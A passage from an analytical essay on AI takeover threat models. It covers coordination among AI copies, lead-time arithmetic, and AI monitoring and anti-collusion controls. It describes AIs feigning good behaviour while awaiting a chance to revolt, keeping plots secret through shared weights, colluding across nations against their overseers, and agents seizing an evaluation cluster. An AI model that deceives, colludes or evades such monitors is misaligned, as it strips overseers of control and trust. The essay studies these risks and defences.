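Karnofsky's argument depends even more on two assumptions about behaviour than on the arithmetic. He assumes that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves why they would want to for later. He also expects people to create most of the copies, because AI workers are profitable, and to put them in charge of company decisions, robots and perhaps weapons. In his scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity. He compares them to a population before a revolution, which avoids hopeless isolated attacks and then rises when people see a chance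 of success.

Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off the computers, but he thinks a large population of AIs would find somewhere safe to run, for example by recruiting human allies. If people instead kept human-level AI rare, a single escaped system could multiply on rented hardware, with few other AIs competing for that hardware.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle to running a billion copies of an AI than this argument suggests. That many copies would need all the computers used for the largest training run, and very few places have that many computers. An escaped AI that could rent only a thousandth as many could run a million copies. These would be a formidable organisation if they stayed hidden, but they would not rival humanity in numbers. The argument is much stronger if people already use AI throughout the economy and depend on it.

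### Many systems and no winner

Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes a world that has come to depend on AI systems. The systems become very good at pursuing measurable goals, such as profits or lower reported crime, which gradually drift away from what people want. Some systems also learn that influence helps them succeed in training, and they behave well as long as doing so helps them gain it. Then a war or natural disaster causes some systems to fail, others that depend on them fail too, and people find that they can no longer run things without AI. This requires no secret leader or plan shared by all the systems.

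*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a "production web" in which companies automate their management one after another because automated companies grow faster. These companies trade mostly with each other, and regulators can no longer follow what they do. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. Each AI could be serving its company exactly as its designers intended, which is also true of much of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Nobody in the scenario has a decisive strategic advantage, so there is no leader for the others to unite against.

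By 2026 Christiano expected things to happen much faster. In the Hinton Lectures, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he defined a takeover as AI systems running the world as humans do now, with anyone who wanted to stop them as ineffective as an ordinary person against the US military. He put the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon* (2026), he told the audience that in four years the world could have billions of systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

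Christiano wrote in the 2014 reading group that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict because the world was completely unprepared, but that he would be quite surprised if it were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if development did not slow down, and thought companies' security and risk assessment were not ready for it. His change of view therefore reflects disappointment with human preparations as well as faster progress in AI.

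### AI that speeds up AI research

In the AI 2027 scenario, a leading American company uses AI to do AI research, and each model helps to build a better one. By September 2027, the company runs 300,000 copies of its best model at about 50 times human speed. That amounts to the work of 15 million people, far fewer than in Karnofsky's calculation, but these copies are better than human researchers and work on one project. *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, explains that China steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and stays close behind in an arms race. In one of the two endings, the Americans fear losing the race, so they keep using an AI they have reason to distrust.

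The non-profit evaluator METR has since estimated how much AI speeds up research at a real company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to confidential research and unreleased models. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might have helped competitors.

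The AI Futures Project responded five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The team calculated that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November 2026. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

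In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent.

METR's figures suggest that AI has not yet reached what Bostrom called the "crossover", the point at which an AI's own work becomes the main cause of its improvement. If AI adds 0.7 to a total pace of 1.9, it accounts for somewhat less than 40 percent of current progress, though this comparison is rough because people and AI do much of the work together. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* also reports METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important stages of training. But METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would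 slow progress over the following year.

### What a lead in time is worth

How far a faster pace would favour the leader depends on its lead. If capability doubles every D months, and a follower reaches each level L months after the leader, the leader's capability is greater by a factor of

2^(L/D)

| Lag | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
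| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 4 | 64 |

A three-month lead gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. But to be 10,000 times as capable as a rival three months behind, the leader would need to double its capability about every week, or about every two weeks to be 100 times as capable.

The lag is easiest to measure for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each one's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3, another Chinese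 model, and Claude Opus 5.5. It adds that recent Chinese models fall short especially in areas such as cybersecurity, which may matter more in a struggle for power than general ability.

These lags show how soon almost anyone can get the capabilities that the leader sells today. They overstate its lead over its nearest competitors, since models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rank between Claude Fable 5.2, the leader, and Kimi. They may also understate the gap between the best AI in the world and the best that anyone can download, because the best AI may be unreleased, as the models METR studied at Anthropic were. If a company's best private model is two months ahead of its best public one, a model that is three months behind the public one is five months behind the private one.

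To convert a lag in time into a ratio of capability, researchers need a measure that can double. One such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model completes half the time. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that closed models' time horizon doubles every 5.5 months. The leading closed model could therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Open models' time horizon had been doubling every 3.9 months, so if both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, compared with 7 in METR's original estimate. At the faster rate, a model three months ahead could handle tasks 1.8 times as long.

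When progress is faster, a lag of the same length produces a larger gap in capability. If the leader and its followers both progressed 1.9 times as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, Mozilla's ratio would rise from 1.74 to about 2.9. The gap would grow much more if only the leader sped up. For example, a leader might start three months ahead, with capability doubling for every six months of progress at the old rate. If the leader then made 1.9 months of such progress each month while the follower made one, its lead after a year would equal 13.8 months of progress at the old rate, and the ratio would have grown from 1.4 to 4.9.

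Followers can try to prevent this by using the leader's public models in their own research or by stealing from the leader. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. A theft would remove most of the leader's advantage but also give more people access to a dangerous system. Christiano told Patel that the risk of theft would put a company at a serious disadvantage if it slowed down when it most needed to, because its rivals might already have what it was holding back.

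### Why a better score is not the same as more power

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to ratios, because the ratio between two models' scores depends on the index. On the index that Raschka used, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 9 percent higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro (368 to 337). On another index, which Tom's Hardware reports, the same model's lead was 38 percent (65 to 47). Similarly, the number for 20 degrees Celsius is twice the number for 10 degrees, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

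Tests also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging all past models by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that METR's researchers have the same difficulty with new models.

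A time horizon is more meaningful than an index score, but how much a longer one matters depends on the task. Mozilla notes that both kinds of model could do tasks of less than eight hours and neither could do tasks of more than twelve, so the leader's advantage was useful only for tasks in between. The advantage also varied with the type of work. The open model Kimi K3 led in most areas of website coding but trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points in professional knowledge work. By the Elo formula, that gap means Fable 5 would win about 63 percent of head-to-head comparisons.

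A large gain in ability at particular jobs may have a much smaller effect on the overall result. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's progress had only about doubled. The employees may have overestimated their gains, but some parts of research also depend on experiments, computing power or decisions that faster workers do not speed up.

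Power depends on resources as well as ability. In a simple contest where each side's strength is capability multiplied by resources, an AI twice as capable as its opponents but with a tenth of their resources would have a fifth of their strength. With equal resources, it would have a 67 percent chance of winning under Tullock's formula if m is 1, and an 89 percent chance if m is 3. The same advantage in capability could therefore mean likely defeat or likely victory, depending on facts that no benchmark measures.

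### Whether copies count as one agent

A leader with the best model can run many copies of it, so the leader's strength also depends on how well the copies work together. The copies have the same weights and tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. They can share what they learn almost instantly, without years of education. A group of people usually has to spend much more time explaining, persuading and working out whom to trust.

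Copies of a model with the same weights do not necessarily have the same aim. If two companies use the same model to negotiate a contract, one copy may try to raise the price while the other tries to lower it. Each is doing what its users want and has no reason to share its company's secrets. The copies would act as one agent against humanity only if they shared a goal about the world that outweighed their separate assignments. A wish to survive would not be enough, because each copy might want itself, rather than the others, to survive.

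The copies in Karnofsky's army would also need to agree on what was happening. They would need something like a general staff, with a current picture of the whole world and a plan each copy could follow. Copies in different companies would see different evidence, and their operators could cut or monitor the connections between them. A copy that received a call to revolt would have to decide whether the message came from another copy or from a human testing its loyalty.

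Copies of an AI might be similar enough to coordinate without exchanging messages. If one copy concludes that it is time to act, it can expect others with the same evidence to conclude the same thing. This would work best after an event they all knew about, such as an announcement that their developer would soon replace them.

Similarity also makes it easier to keep a secret. Suppose that each of 1,000 conspirators has a 1 percent chance of revealing the plan. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reveals it is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. If they are so alike that either all of them reveal it or none do, the chance is 99 percent. For real copies of an AI, the chance would be somewhere in between, since they receive different inputs and usually generate text with some randomness.

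The disadvantage of copies of one AI is that they also make the same mistakes, as many of the Metaculus forecasting bots probably did. A trick that fools one copy may fool all of them, and people can test the trick on one copy thousands of times in private before they try it on the rest.

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster that ran their evaluation, an incident known as the Hugging Face hack. Christiano and Wiblin write that Christiano argued in the lectures that events followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. However, the agents did not treat humans as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take full control. The hack is good evidence that agents can seize computers that nobody meant them to control, even without a grand shared purpose, but weaker evidence that copies in different companies, with different jobs, would join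 forces.

### AI on the human side

People would have AI systems too. In a 2007 talk quoted by a member of the 2014 reading group, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro said that humans would probably be unable to monitor AIs faster and more powerful than themselves, but that AIs could monitor each other. He hoped for a large community of humans and AIs under a common constitution, in which everyone had an interest in stopping rule-breakers.

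If other AI systems helped humans resist a rebellious one, comparing that AI with unaided humans would be misleading. With a three-month lead, it would face all the other systems combined, many of them nearly as capable and together running on far more computers. They could find flaws in software before it did and recognise plans that no human could follow. To prevail, it would need a very large lead over these systems to make up for their numbers.

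Karnofsky argues that spreading AI among many companies and governments creates a balance of power between them, but that this would not help if the AIs had goals different from humanity's and were willing to cooperate with each other. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of humans.

Changing sides is especially damaging because it weakens one side and strengthens the other. Suppose 300 AIs defend humanity against 100 equally capable ones. If a third of the defenders defect, each side has 200. If there were 1,000 defenders against 100, the sides would be equal after 45 percent defected. The defenders lose their advantage in numbers, however large, if half of them change sides. When all the defenders are copies of one model, they may well defect together.

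AI 2027 describes collusion of this kind. In the ending where the race continues, American and Chinese AIs negotiate on behalf of their governments and agree to build a common successor. It is supposed to keep the peace, but it is actually loyal to the AIs that designed it. The two governments had relied on their AIs being rivals, but the AIs had more to gain by cooperating with each other than by serving the people they represented.

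Colluding against humans would not be easy for AIs. An AI that proposed a plot could not be sure that another AI shared its aims, or that the other would not report the plot for a reward. An AI that wanted to maximise its own company's profits might gain nothing from having a rival company's AI in charge instead of humans. It would also have to trust its partners to keep their promises once humans could no longer enforce them. Collusion would be easier if similar training had given the AIs shared aims, or if they all expected people to delete or retrain them.

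People can make collusion harder by using models from different developers and limiting communication between them. They can also offer an AI a reward for exposing a plot. Researchers at Redwood Research have tested ways to have one copy of GPT-4 check code written by another, with measures to prevent collusion. The people running such a system could, for example, plant flaws in the code themselves. A checker that could not tell these from the other copy's flaws would risk exposing itself whenever it failed to report a flaw.

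Another option is to check newer models with older ones that are too weak to plot effectively. But a weaker model may miss what a stronger one is doing, and faster progress would widen the gap between them. If capability doubled every month, the newest model would be 64 times as capable as a trusted model six months old. BetaKit reports that Christiano expects people to have to rely on AI to review other AI anyway, because he thinks large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for humans to follow. People would then depend on the AI reviewers' honesty when they were least able to check it.
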